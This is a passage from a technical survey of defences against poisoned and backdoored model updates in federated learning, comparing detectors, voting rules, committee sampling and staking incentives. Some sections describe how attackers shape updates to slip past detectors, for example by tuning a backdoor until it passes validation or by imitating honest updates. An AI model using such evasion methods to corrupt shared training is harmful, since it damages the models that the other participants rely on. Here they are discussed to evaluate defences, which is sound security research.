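where $l_i$ is the average loss of the participant's own model over all rounds so far and $l_j$ is the average loss of the model it received. If the participant's own loss is 0.5 and the other model's is 1.0, the weight is 0.37. Once the participant's loss has fallen to 0.1, a model with a loss of 0.6 gets a weight of only 0.007, although the gap is the same. The filter therefore becomes stricter as training succeeds.

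Feng and colleagues tested Sentinel with ten participants, of whom 10%, 50% or 80% were attackers. They measured the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a class's examples that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. On IID data, random noise in the attackers' models lowered the score by at most 0.04, even with 80% attackers. Krum and the median need most of the updates to be honest, but a Sentinel participant relies on its own data and can in principle resist any number of attackers.

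That reliance becomes a weakness when participants' data differ. On CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and no attack, Sentinel scored 0.448, against 0.599 for plain averaging. It also did worse than plain averaging under untargeted label flipping on non-IID data. Feng and colleagues explain that both the similarity filter and the loss test penalise honest participants whose data contain unusual patterns.

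### Checking errors class by class

A well-made backdoor barely changes overall accuracy, so BaFFLe, by Andreina and colleagues, checks for changes in the errors on individual classes. The server sends the new combined model, along with recent models that passed, to ten randomly chosen participants. Each participant runs all these models on its own data and records two figures for every class: the share of its examples that belong to the class but get another label, and the share that wrongly get this label. It then calculates how these figures changed from each model to the next, which gives 20 numbers per step when there are ten classes.

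Normal training steps resemble one another. A backdoor that makes the model label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds will probably also affect how it classifies other cars and birds, which makes the step stand out. The participant measures this with the local outlier factor, which compares a point's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own. A value well above 1 marks an isolated point. The participant votes against the new model if its factor is higher than the average for the last few accepted models. This threshold comes from the participant's own measurements, so setting it doesn't require a record of known attacks.

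Andreina and colleagues simulated 100 participants on CIFAR-10 and 3,550 on FEMNIST, with one attacker using model replacement on an already well-trained model. The server rejected a model if at least five of the ten validators voted against it. With a history of 20 steps, the validators caught every poisoned model on both datasets, although none of them held any examples of the backdoor. They wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean models on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST. When the server tested models alone on its own small dataset, it rejected 11% to 19% of the clean CIFAR-10 models. The researchers reported an overall false-positive rate below 5% for the versions in which participants vote.

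BaFFLe's detection rate depends heavily on the length of the history. With ten steps instead of 20, it missed every poisoned model on FEMNIST. With 30, the ten validators missed as many as 60% on CIFAR-10. Andreina and colleagues chose 20 after comparing these results, so this setting also depends on knowing which models were poisoned.

They then let the attacker adapt by adjusting its update until the model passed the test on the attacker's own data. They tried three ways of dividing the data between server and participants, and the participants missed 11% of these attacks in one case and none in the other two. The attacker can correct the errors it sees, but it can't check how the model behaves on images that only other people have. Real differences between participants' data, which hurt Krum and Sentinel, therefore help this defence.

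All these tests used model replacement, which changes the whole model in one round. A backdoor built up over many rounds would change the error rates less at each step, and each slightly poisoned model that passed would join the history BaFFLe uses to judge later models. Its success against a sudden attack may therefore not carry over to a slow one.

### A judge trained on public data

In *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025), all participants use one detector, called the judge model. A customer who wants a classifier supplies an initial model and a public dataset. Each participant trains the model on the public images and records its gradients, the parameter changes computed from each small batch of images. The participant computes nine statistics of the gradients per batch, such as the average and the spread, and summarises each statistic by five figures across all batches, which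 gives 45 numbers. It repeats this several times to imitate a group of honest trainers.

Every participant submits an isolation forest trained on the 45-number summaries. This algorithm repeatedly splits data at random and treats points that are quickly separated from the rest as anomalies. All participants test all the forests on clean public images that they kept aside, and the forest with the most votes is used to check updates. To check an update, a participant loads it, calculates its gradients on the public images without applying them, and runs the 45 numbers through the chosen forest. An update enters the average if more than half of the participants find it acceptable.

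The selection test uses clean images, so a forest that approves everything should score as well as a good one. An attacker could therefore submit a useless forest and have a fair chance of winning the vote. Every participant also has a copy of the chosen forest, so an attacker can test its update against that copy in private and weaken the update until it passes.

Carney and colleagues did not test either possibility. Their attackers only relabelled 35% of their training images, calling dogs cats. With 25% of participants dishonest, the judge caught about 95% to 100% of poisoned updates in most epochs, but its F1 score stayed at around 70% to 75%. Applied to detection, F1 is

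$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where recall $R$ is the share of poisoned updates that the test catches and precision $P$ is the share of rejected updates that really are poisoned. The two results together imply a precision of roughly 54% to 62%, so the judge also rejected about 19% to 29% of honest updates.

The shared model nevertheless stayed above 98% accurate with up to 35% of participants dishonest. This may be largely because the model had already learned from a large collection of photographs and only had to tell cats from dogs. The researchers give no result for undefended training, so it is unclear how much damage the attack would have done.

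### Length and direction

Hospitals may have no public dataset to share, and a validator's own data can be a poor test of other trainers' updates. PoCQ therefore returns to comparing updates, but without requiring anyone to hold all of them. Four to six validators judge each trainer, so each validator receives updates from only a few trainers. It compares each of these updates with all the others it received and with its own.

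The network in Abed and colleagues' experiment has four layers. For each layer, the validator divides the norm (length) of the change by that layer's median norm in the reference updates. A ratio above 2.5 or below 0.1 counts as abnormal, and the validator rejects an update with at least two abnormal layers. It allows one abnormal layer because an honest trainer with an unusual mix of classes may well produce one.

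| Layer | Trainer's length | Median of the others | Ratio | Abnormal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | no |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | no |
| 3 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | yes |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 2.75 | yes |

This invented update would fail. But reversing its sign would not change any length, so the validator also calculates the cosine similarity between the update and the coordinate median of the reference updates, and rejects the update if the result is below −0.1. The limit is just below zero so that an update unrelated to the others can pass.

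The length test is good at finding random noise because small amounts add up over many parameters. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each of $d$ parameters has a total length of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

Noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.004$ across 1.66 million parameters has a Euclidean norm of about 5.2. Abed and colleagues found a sharp boundary between $\sigma = 0.002$, where PoCQ excluded 13% of the noisy updates, and 0.004, where it excluded 93%. At 0.008 it excluded all of them. Noise below the boundary did little harm to accuracy.

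Each test flags an attack that the other mostly misses. Under Gaussian noise, the length test raised 5.28 flags per round across all validators and the direction test raised none. Under sign flipping, the length test raised 0.36 and the direction test 6.20.

Both tests assume that most of the reference updates are honest. Abed and colleagues tested this assumption by raising the number of sign-flipping attackers among the 20 participants. Accuracy was still 77.6% with eight attackers but fell to 13.2% with ten. At that point the validators rejected 96% of honest updates, because the reversed direction had become the normal one. Larger committees did not help, since they contained the same proportion of attackers.

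### Poisoned updates caught and honest updates lost

Abed and colleagues also compared PoCQ with their own reruns of VBFL and LBFL. Four of the 20 participants were attackers. The table shows averages over the five attacks from the previous section.

| | PoCQ | VBFL | LBFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-IID: poisoned updates excluded | 39.3% | 28.9% | 57.6% |
| Non-IID: honest updates excluded | 1.1% | 7.7% | 76.5% |
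| Non-IID: precision | 0.581 | 0.391 | 0.181 |
| IID: poisoned updates excluded | 40.9% | 34.3% | 61.6% |
| IID: honest updates excluded | 0.2% | 35.7% | 45.6% |
| IID: precision | 0.878 | 0.171 | 0.287 |

LBFL caught the most poisoned updates, but only because it rejected most updates, poisoned or not. A fifth of the participants were attackers, so a validator that rejected updates at random would have a precision of about 0.2. LBFL's precision on non-IID data was slightly lower than that.

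Rejecting honest updates can lower accuracy more than the attack does. On non-IID data with no attackers, LBFL excluded 81% of honest updates and reached 71.0% accuracy, while averaging without a defence reached 77.6%. Across the five attacks on non-IID data, LBFL barred 42 of 80 honest participants from the network at some point, VBFL barred 25 and PoCQ barred four.

PoCQ's results vary more between attacks than the averages suggest. On non-IID data it excluded 93% of noisy updates and 91% of sign-flipped ones, but only 7.5% of Fang updates, 5% of Min-Max updates and no LIE updates. It therefore detects crude attacks well but is close to useless against attackers who imitate honest updates. With four attackers, this made little difference to accuracy. PoCQ and undefended averaging were within half a point of each other under both LIE and Fang, with averaging slightly ahead.

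The comparison has weaknesses that mostly favour PoCQ. It covers only one dataset. Abed and colleagues' version of VBFL also trains each received model further on the validator's data before measuring its accuracy, whereas the algorithm Chen and colleagues published tests the model as it arrives. Abed and colleagues attribute VBFL's failure to catch any noisy updates on IID data to this extra training, which they say repaired the damage before the validator could measure it. However, they helped VBFL and LBFL on non-IID data by loosening their thresholds, because at the published settings both systems rejected almost all honest updates and training stopped.

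### Why a LIE update looks more typical than an honest one

In Abed and colleagues' non-IID runs, the attackers' LIE updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.692 with the group's reference direction, while honest updates averaged only 0.226.

The reason is that a LIE attacker starts from the average of all honest updates. Each honest update has a part that all participants share, because they are learning the same task, and a part that comes from the participant's own images. Averaging keeps the shared part and cancels much of the rest. Suppose that the individual part is four times as long as the shared part and at right angles to it, and that the individual parts of different participants are unrelated. The cosine similarity between one honest update and the shared direction is then

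$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4^2}} \approx 0.24$$

For the average of 16 honest updates, the individual part is only a quarter as long as for one update ($\sqrt{16} = 4$), which gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1}} \approx 0.71$$

This simple model gives values close to the measured ones, although it leaves out the attacker's harmful shift and the small number of updates in a validator's reference. The attackers' updates may also raise one another's scores, since some of them end up in the reference used to score the others.

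A stricter limit would make PoCQ less accurate. If it required a cosine similarity of at least 0.4, for example, it would reject most honest updates while still accepting a typical LIE update. Abed and colleagues conclude that catching such attacks requires a signal other than geometry, and suggest checking whether a participant's updates stay consistent over time. Imitation would be harder in a real PoCQ network than in the simulation, because participants must publish a hash commitment before anyone reveals an update, so an attacker could copy only the patterns of earlier rounds.

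### What validation costs

Validation takes up hardware time that peers could otherwise spend on training. Abed and colleagues measured 125 milliseconds per validator per round for PoCQ, 253 for LBFL and 1,530 for VBFL. PoCQ only reads through the parameters a few times, whereas the others train a model. The gap between PoCQ and VBFL would probably be smaller with VBFL's published algorithm, in which a validator trains one model per round, however many updates it judges.

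PoCQ loses most of its time advantage over LBFL in other steps because its participants sign and check more messages. All steps other than local training took 296 milliseconds per participant per round in PoCQ, 308 in LBFL and 1,611 in VBFL. Local training took about 3,600 milliseconds, so these steps lengthened a round by about 8% in PoCQ and 45% in VBFL.

BaFFLe instead uses a lot of bandwidth. With models of about 10 megabytes and a history of 20 steps, the server sends each validator around 200 megabytes. Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression would reduce this to 20 megabytes. A validator chosen again within 20 rounds needs to download only the models it has missed.

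### What peers learn from each other's updates

Most of these tests share a participant's update with its peers, who may be able to reconstruct training examples from it. VBFL sends every update to all validators, while PoCQ sends each update only to its four to six assigned validators and records only its hash and four layer lengths on the public ledger. A hospital may still object that these validators include its competitors.

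Andreina and colleagues test only the combined model, so their defence, BaFFLe, works with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates. However, when the combined model fails, the server must throw out the whole round, including honest participants' updates, and it can't tell who sent the poisoned one. An attacker who gets into many rounds could waste all of them without being identified.

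Other systems use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets participants prove an update meets a rule without revealing the update. In *SLVR*, Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) review three of these systems, RoFL, EIFFeL and ELSA, and find that the proofs cover only simple properties of a single update, chiefly its length. EIFFeL allows more kinds of checks but needs public data to set their limits.

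SLVR makes it possible to test an update's accuracy while the update and the test data stay hidden. It relies on secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing separately. To share the number 7 among three computers, a participant could send 52 to the first, 81 to the second and 76 to the third. These add up to 209, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 101. Any two of the pieces reveal nothing about the 7. Computers that hold such pieces can add and multiply the hidden numbers by exchanging further pieces, which is enough to run a classifier.

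Each participant splits its update and a sample of its own labelled data among a group of computers. For every update, the computers pick $2m+1$ participants at random, where $m$ is the assumed number of attackers, and use those participants' data to measure how much the update changes the shared model's accuracy. With ten attackers among 100 participants, the computers test each update on 21 datasets, drop the five highest and five lowest results, and average the other 11. They then keep the 90 updates with the best averages, set to zero any that are much longer than the median, and reveal only the sum.

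SLVR uses the before-and-after comparison that failed in VBFL, but it can work here because SLVR ranks the updates instead of applying a fixed tolerance. If training on local data lowers the accuracy of all honest updates by a similar amount, they still rank above a more harmful update.

Choi and colleagues tested SLVR on 100 participants with non-IID data ($\alpha = 0.5$), ten of whom were attackers. SLVR and simpler checks such as length limits performed about equally well against noise, label flipping and sign flipping. But when attackers knew the defence and designed their updates around it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 500 rounds was 73.3% with SLVR and between 12.2% and 29.1% with the four simpler checks. SLVR reached this accuracy even though the attackers could dictate the result of every test that used their own data.

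Length limits failed in this experiment, where 10% of participants were dishonest. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that such limits keep the loss to one point, but they assumed that at most 0.1% of participants were dishonest. A small network that anyone can join is closer to the conditions that Choi and colleagues tested.

SLVR requires more than half of the computers that hold the pieces to be honest, and somebody must estimate the number of attackers. The method always discards that many updates, even when everyone is honest. Choi and colleagues also leave open what an attacker could learn from the combined model, which all participants receive. Because the computers never reveal which updates failed, a network that uses SLVR in this form could not take away a poisoner's deposit.

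## How do peers' votes become a decision?

Validators who test the same update can reach different verdicts, because their data differ or because some of them lie. The network needs a rule for combining these verdicts into one decision that every participant applies. Existing designs differ mainly in what validators vote on and whose votes count more.

### One vote per update or one per round

In Chen and colleagues' VBFL, every validator votes on every update, and the devices average only the updates with at least as many positive votes as negative ones. In Abed and colleagues' PoCQ, only the four to six validators assigned to a trainer vote on each of its updates.

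In groups this small, the treatment of ties matters. Suppose four validators have equal votes and two of them lie. VBFL counts a 2–2 tie as approval, so the two liars can get a poisoned update accepted, but they would need a third to block an honest one. PoCQ accepts an update only if it wins more than half of the vote, so two liars can block an honest update but can't get a poisoned one accepted.

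Other designs hold a single vote on the combined model. In BaFFLe, by Andreina and colleagues, the server goes back to the previous model if enough validators reject the new one. Dong and colleagues let randomly chosen voters decide by majority whether to apply the round's combined update.

A single vote is simpler, but each rejection costs a whole round. If 5% of a large pool of trainers are attackers and ten trainers take part in each round, the share of rounds with at least one attacker is

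$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

A network that detected every poisoned model would therefore discard 40% of its rounds. If peers voted on each update instead, the network would discard only the poisoned updates.

Validators may also fail to vote. Andreina and colleagues suggest that the server could accept a model by default unless enough validators reject it. This keeps training going when devices drop out, but helps an attacker who can knock honest validators offline.

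### Heads, deposits and reputation

One vote per identity invites Sybil attacks. *AuditFL* (2026) describes how proof-of-stake blockchains avoid this problem when they choose who proposes the next block. A participant with stake $\mathrm{st}_i$, out of a total of $\mathrm{ST}$, is eligible with a probability of about

$$\tau\,\frac{\mathrm{st}_i}{\mathrm{ST}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how often blocks appear. Someone with 10% of the stake can expect the same number of turns with one identity as with a hundred. The same principle works for votes. Dong and colleagues keep one vote per head but require the same fixed deposit from every voter, so ten votes cost ten deposits.

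*ZK-HybridFL* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026) replaces the ballot with a ledger in which each new block builds on several earlier ones. A block contains one trainer's model and a proof of how well it performed on that trainer's test data. Before adding a block, a trainer checks the proofs in some recent blocks and builds on those with the lowest loss. This counts as support for the chosen blocks and every block beneath them, in proportion to the trainer's stake, which is the number of tokens it has locked up as a deposit. The network confirms a block once its total support passes a threshold. For example, a block from a trainer with 10% of the stake reaches 55% support if trainers with 15% and 30% build on it.

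The published formula adds a trainer's weight again each time that trainer contributes another block. Taken literally, this would let a single trainer confirm its own model by building on it repeatedly, so a working system would have to count each supporter only once. If a participant disputes a block, a committee decides whether to remove it, and more than two thirds of the members must agree to the removal. The designers assume that this committee is trustworthy.

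Weighting by deposit favours whoever has the most money. PoCQ uses reputation instead, a score between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5. An update's score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_j z_j R_j}{\sum_j R_j}$$

where $R_j$ is validator $j$'s reputation and $z_j$ is 1 for a vote to accept and 0 for a vote to reject. The network accepts the update if $S$ is above 0.5. Suppose that two validators with reputations of 0.9 and 0.8 vote to accept, while three with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 vote to reject. The score is 1.7/2.7 = 0.63, so the update passes although most of the validators opposed it.

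A validator's reputation depends on whether the network accepts its own updates, so a participant can gain voting power by training well even if it votes dishonestly. PoCQ's tests excluded no LIE updates on non-IID data, so attackers using LIE could build and keep a high reputation. Catching them requires separate checks on the votes themselves.

In PoCQ, a trainer's reputation also sets the weight of its accepted update in the average, as deposits do in ZK-HybridFL. In both designs, a participant who gains influence over the votes also gains influence over the model.

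VBFL counts validators' votes equally but uses stake, the rewards a participant has accumulated, to decide whose record of the votes is valid. Several miners each compile a block, and the network adopts the one from the miner with the most stake, so a single participant controls the record for that round. Abed and colleagues warn that always choosing the participant with the highest score could let one node monopolise the role, and they instead choose by a lottery weighted by reputation.

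### How many liars can a vote absorb?

Honest validators make mistakes too, so a simple majority may not be enough. Suppose $n$ validators vote on a model, $m$ of them are dishonest, and a share $p$ of the honest ones judge correctly. The network rejects the model if at least $q$ validators, the quorum, vote against it.

If the model is clean, the liars and the mistaken honest validators vote against it. The quorum must be larger than the two groups together:

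$$m + (1-p)(n-m) < q$$

If the model is poisoned, only the honest validators who judge correctly vote against it. There must be enough of them to reach the quorum:

$$q \le p(n-m)$$

Both conditions can hold only if $m + (1-p)(n-m)$ is smaller than $p(n-m)$. Solving for the dishonest share gives

$$\frac{m}{n} < \frac{2p-1}{2p}$$

| Honest validators who judge correctly | The dishonest share must stay below |
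|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 80% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 50% | 0% |

Suppose two of ten validators are dishonest and always vote the wrong way, while six of the eight honest ones judge correctly. A clean model gets four votes against it and a poisoned one gets six, so a quorum of five or six votes against a model rejects only the poisoned one. If four validators are dishonest and five of the six honest ones judge correctly, both models get five votes against them, and no quorum would reject only the poisoned one.

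Andreina and colleagues derive this condition for BaFFLe but later use a looser one. When attackers adapted to the defence, up to five of the ten validators misjudged a poisoned model. The researchers estimate that the vote could withstand up to three liars, whereas the condition above allows none at $p = 0.5$. Their estimate requires only that the honest validators who recognise a poisoned model outnumber the liars. It ignores the chance that honest validators reject clean models, so it holds only if none of them do.

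Validators probably voted against some clean models by mistake, because BaFFLe rejected 2% to 3% of clean CIFAR-10 models with a quorum of five. If validators err independently, each wrongly rejects nearly a fifth of clean models. With that rate in the first condition and a detection rate of one half in the second, both conditions can hold with two liars among ten validators.

The researchers also tried quorums from three to nine. On CIFAR-10, quorums of five to seven gave the best balance between missed attacks and false alarms. On FEMNIST, every quorum worked perfectly because all validators recognised the attack. The researchers describe no lying validators in these tests, so the results reflect only honest mistakes.

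### Why agreement can require two thirds

A bare majority can be enough when a server or a smart contract counts the votes, because everyone sees the same result. Without a common count, validators must send their votes to one another. A dishonest validator can then tell some peers that it accepts a model and others that it rejects it. Messages may also arrive late or not at all.

Suppose that $f$ of the $n$ validators are dishonest. An honest validator cannot insist on hearing from more than $n-f$ of them, because the dishonest ones may never answer. Two honest validators may therefore act on different sets of $n-f$ votes. The two sets have at least this many members in common:

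$$2(n-f) - n = n - 2f$$

If all the common members were dishonest, they could support one model in the first set and a different model in the second. The network would split, and participants would start the next round from different parameters. At least one common member must be honest, because an honest validator supports only one model. This requires $n - 2f > f$, or

$$n > 3f$$

The vote therefore works only if fewer than a third of the validators are dishonest. With seven validators, two of them dishonest, each set has five votes, so any two sets share at least three validators, at least one of whom is honest. With six validators, two of them dishonest, each set has four votes, and two sets may share only the two dishonest validators.

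### BlockDFL's two stages of scoring

*BlockDFL* (Qin, Yan and colleagues, 2022) applies this rule to federated learning without a server. It simplifies practical Byzantine fault tolerance, an agreement protocol that Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov published in 1999. In the standard setup, 50 participants take new roles each round, with eight as aggregators, seven as validators (called verifiers) and 35 as trainers.

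Stake in BlockDFL is a record of rewards. Everyone starts with 10 units, and those who contribute to an accepted model earn 5 more. A round proceeds as follows:

1. The participants derive the roles from the hash of the last block. Those with more stake are more likely to become aggregators or validators.
2. Trainers send their updates to the aggregators. To save bandwidth and protect their data, they send only the largest 10% or so of the changes.
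3. Each aggregator draws 15 of the updates it has received, favouring trainers with more stake. It tests each one on a sample of its own training data and discards the half with the lower accuracy. It then picks five of the rest at random, with a slight preference for accurate ones, and averages them into a candidate.
4. The validators score the candidates with Krum and vote on them one at a time.

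For each candidate, the validators first exchange messages to confirm that they are judging the same one. Each then sends a signed vote to the leader, the first validator chosen in the round. A validator votes in favour only if the candidate's Krum score beats those of at least two thirds of all candidates. With eight candidates, a candidate must beat at least six of the other seven, so only the best two can pass.

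A candidate needs more than two thirds of the votes, or at least five of the seven. Once three peers vote against a candidate, the leader moves on to the next. If no candidate passes, the leader publishes an empty block and everyone keeps the old model. A dishonest leader can waste a round by ignoring votes and publishing an empty block, but it can't approve a candidate without five signatures.

Qin and colleagues use accuracy tests for single updates because Krum performs poorly on non-IID data. They use Krum to score the candidates because validators with the same candidates calculate the same scores. This brings $p$ in the quorum condition close to 1 for the final vote, but if Krum scores a bad candidate best, all the honest validators will make the same mistake.

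### The luck of the draw

These limits apply to the validators who vote in a given round, and a small committee may contain a much larger share of liars than the network does. Suppose that a share $d$ of a large population is dishonest and that the network draws a committee of $c$ members at random, where $c$ is odd. The chance of a dishonest majority is

$$\sum_{k=(c+1)/2}^{c} \binom{c}{k}\, d^k (1-d)^{c-k}$$

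The table shows the results for $d = 0.3$, with one new committee in each of 50 rounds.

| Committee size | Dishonest majority in a given round | Expected number of such rounds in 50 | Chance of at least one in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 8.2 | over 99.9% |
| 21 | 2.6% | 1.3 | 74% |
| 51 | 0.14% | 0.07 | 7% |

With a committee of five, dishonest peers would thus decide the vote about eight times in a 50-round training run. Even with 21 members, they would probably do so at least once, and one round can be enough to plant a backdoor. Keeping the risk for the whole run below 1% requires roughly 70 members.

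A stricter threshold protects the model but makes it easier to stop training. If a committee of 21 needs more than two thirds of its votes to approve a model, dishonest members can force an approval in only about 0.01% of rounds. They can block approval whenever they hold at least seven seats, which happens in 45% of rounds.

Voting on each update, rather than on the combined model, requires drawing many more committees. PoCQ's simulations have 20 participants, four of them liars. If each trainer gets five validators drawn at random from the other 19, and all votes count equally, an honest trainer faces a dishonest majority 3.7% of the time. Over 50 rounds the 16 honest trainers receive 800 verdicts, so the liars could block about 30 honest updates. But each wrong verdict affects only one update, whereas a wrong verdict on a combined model affects the whole round.

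Sampling also helps explain why BlockDFL resisted attacks in Qin and colleagues' tests when 40% of participants were dishonest, although its voting rule is safe only below one third. With 20 dishonest participants among 50 and equal stakes, the first committee of seven has at least five honest members in 41% of draws and at least five dishonest ones in 8%. In the other 51%, neither side can approve anything, and the round ends with an empty block.

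Only accepted models earn stake. Honest validators can therefore expect to gain it about five times as often at the start, which improves their chances of selection in later rounds. Qin and colleagues attribute their result to this growth in honest stake. Their explanation depends on dishonest participants attacking from the beginning. If they behaved honestly for a while, they would collect stake at the same rate as everyone else and could use the influence they had gained to attack later.

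### From a share of the stake to a majority of heads

DICE, by Lin and colleagues, uses stake to fill its committees but also relies on a headcount. It splits the work of checking a round into small tasks arranged in a tree. Each task at the bottom tests one trainer's update, and each task above combines the results of two tasks below it. With 64 trainers and a model that validators check in one piece, there are 64 + 63 = 127 tasks. At the recommended setting, a validator has to complete only six.

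The network adopts the first result submitted for a task unless another validator submits a different one. Committees vote only on disputed tasks and on the final task at the top of the tree. A larger deposit raises a member's chance of getting a seat and its expected number of votes. Honest validators all use the same test data and rules, so they should get identical results. The quorum condition then has $p = 1$, and a threshold of one half is enough. If each task can have only one election, Lin and colleagues' formula gives an expected committee size of about 1,360 votes to keep the chance of a wrong committee decision below one in a trillion.

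A false result for an undisputed task survives if no honest validator checks that task. DICE therefore requires a minimum number of validators to complete tasks drawn at random. If $g$ of these validators are honest and each draws six of the 127 tasks, the chance that none of them draws a particular task is

$$\left(1 - \frac{6}{127}\right)^g$$

This falls below one in a trillion when $g$ reaches 571. The network cannot tell which validators are honest, so it must require 571 more votes than the largest possible number of dishonest validators. Lin and colleagues therefore need a limit on how many validators are dishonest, but their basic assumption is only that honest validators hold more than two thirds of the total stake.

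Assuming that honest validators hold most of the stake doesn't by itself limit how many validators are dishonest. For example, if one honest validator deposits 201 tokens and 99 dishonest ones deposit one token each, the honest side holds 67% of the stake, but 99 of the 100 validators are dishonest.

DICE rules out such cases by admitting only deposits between a minimum $E_{\min}$ and 1.5 times that minimum. The average deposit $E_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is then at most $1.5\,E_{\min}$. If honest validators hold a share $h$ of the stake, the dishonest ones together hold $(1-h)\,n\,E_{\mathrm{avg}}$. Each of them has deposited at least $E_{\min}$, so their number is at most

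$$m \le \frac{(1-h)\,n\,E_{\mathrm{avg}}}{E_{\min}} < \frac{1}{3} \cdot \frac{3}{2}\, n = \frac{n}{2}$$

For example, with 100 validators and a minimum deposit of one token, the total is at most 150 tokens. The dishonest validators hold less than a third of that, or less than 50 tokens, so there are fewer than 50 of them.

The actual limit is somewhat tighter, because the cap applies to each validator, not just to the average. Dishonest validators together hold less than half as much stake as honest ones, and no honest validator holds more than 1.5 times the minimum. There are therefore fewer than 0.75 dishonest validators for every honest one, or under 43% of the total.

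By Lin and colleagues' formulas, the guarantee requires at least 1,713 validators for a task with 64 trainers, and 1,428 of them must complete the random checks. That is about 27 validators for every trainer, although each does little work. The rules can cap deposits and count validators, but they cannot ensure that honest participants hold two thirds of the stake. For that, Lin and colleagues rely on rewards and on locked deposits that dishonest validators can lose.

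## When does staking make dishonesty unprofitable?

A deposit deters a dishonest participant only if it expects to lose more by cheating than it could gain. Suppose that a false vote succeeds with probability $P$. The liar then collects a reward $g$ inside the system and a benefit $B$ outside it, such as a payment from a rival of the model's owner. If the vote fails, the liar loses a deposit $D$. Lying pays when

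$$P\,(g+B) > (1-P)\,D$$

Designers set $g$ and $D$. They have no control over $B$, and $P$ depends on how many other validators are willing to lie.

### Stake without a deposit

In VBFL, the design by Chen and colleagues, $D$ is zero because stake is a record of past rewards, not a deposit. A trainer whose update passes the vote earns one unit per training image for each pass through its data, so 3,000 images and five passes earn it 15,000 units. A validator earns one unit for every trainer's signature it checks and one for every vote. In a round with 12 trainers, it earns 24 units whether or not it votes honestly.

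The harshest penalty is to exclude a trainer after the validators reject its updates in six consecutive rounds. Validators face no penalty for false votes. Stake only determines which miner's record of the votes counts.

Chen and colleagues compared the stake rule with proof of work, in which miners race to solve a computational puzzle and the winner writes the record. Three of the 20 devices were dishonest. Under proof of work, a dishonest miner wrote the record in six rounds of one run and ten rounds of another. Under the stake rule, no dishonest miner wrote the record in three runs of 100 rounds.

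The three devices had added noise to their updates from the start, so the validators kept rejecting them and their stake soon stopped growing. They could then win only when all three were drawn as miners, which happens in one random draw out of 1,140. As in BlockDFL, a device could build up stake by training honestly and attack later, here by falsifying the record. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might take over a device with a lot of stake, and rely on randomly changing roles to limit the damage. Rewards also depend on self-reported image counts, so a trainer that claimed 300,000 images instead of 3,000 could gain as much stake from one accepted update as an honest trainer would from 100.

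### Deposits that the majority takes from the minority

Dong and colleagues require a deposit from everybody who trains or votes. A smart contract holds the tokens, and each round has five steps:

1. The system picks trainers and validators at random and takes a fixed deposit from each.
2. The trainers train the shared model on their own data and upload their updates, which the contract averages.
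3. Each validator tests the averaged model on its private data and compares the score with the one from the previous round.
4. The participants adopt the new model if more validators accept it than reject it. A tie counts as a rejection.
5. The contract redistributes the deposits.

In the third step, validator $k$ accepts the model in round $t$ if its score $s_k^t$ satisfies

$$s_k^t \ge (1-\epsilon)\,s_k^{t-1}$$

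with $\epsilon = 0.05$. A validator that measured 0.90 in the previous round thus accepts any score of at least 0.855. Dong and colleagues chose 5% by trial. With a much smaller tolerance, normal fluctuations slowed training down, and with a much larger one, the system failed to remove most of the dishonest clients. The rule compares only one round with the next, so an attacker could spread the damage over several. If every accepted model set the new baseline, ten successive drops of 5% would take the score from 0.90 to 0.54 without a single rejection.

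The validators on the losing side forfeit their deposits to the winning side. Suppose that nine validators deposit 8 tokens each and that four of them vote for a poisoned model. The four lose 8 tokens each. The five honest validators get their deposits back and share the 32 forfeited tokens, which gives them 6.4 each. If $n$ validators deposit $\gamma$ tokens each and $k$ of them are in the majority, each winner gains

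$$\gamma\,\frac{n-k}{k}$$

With five liars among the nine, the same rule gives each liar 6.4 tokens and takes 8 from each honest validator, because the contract can only count votes. If all nine agree, nobody gains tokens, although every validator has used computing time on the test.

If the validators reject the averaged model, every trainer in that round forfeits its deposit to a pool, which the trainers in the next approved round share. A participant that can no longer pay a deposit loses its remaining tokens and has to leave permanently.

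The London company FLock.io paid for part of this work through a research grant. One of the paper's six authors, Jiahao Sun, worked there, and the acknowledgements thank two other people from the company for the experimental simulation.

### Loan defaults and chest X-rays

Dong and colleagues first simulated lenders that jointly predict which borrowers will default, using public records from the company Lending Club. They divided the data evenly and at random among 50 clients and gave each 64 tokens. In every round, five clients trained a small neural network and the other 45 voted. Dishonest trainers used wrong labels but kept their parameters close to the shared model's so that their updates would not stand out.

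The second experiment used 60,000 chest X-rays and a much larger network that looked for ten diseases. The 50 clients received equal numbers of training images, but the data were non-IID. The score for this experiment is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The table gives averages over five runs and uses accuracy as the score for the loans.

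| Dishonest clients | Loans, no defence | Loans, with voting and deposits | X-rays, no defence | X-rays, with voting and deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| 20% | 0.946 | 0.969 | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 0.801 | 0.952 | 0.594 | 0.676 |
| 40% | 0.709 | 0.955 | 0.483 | 0.673 |

Without dishonest clients, plain averaging reached 0.975 on the loans and 0.695 on the X-rays, so the defence recovered most of the performance lost to the attack. At 40%, the undefended X-ray model was no better than guessing. The undefended loan results also varied widely between runs at 40%, with a standard deviation of 0.266, compared with 0.021 for the defended model. At 10%, the defence made almost no difference in either experiment.

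Validators test the average of five updates, so one poisoned update among them may go unnoticed. In the loan run with the fewest dishonest clients (five of 50), the validators approved every model until about round 32. A random draw of five trainers includes at least one attacker 42% of the time, so the validators had probably approved about 13 rounds with a poisoned update by then.

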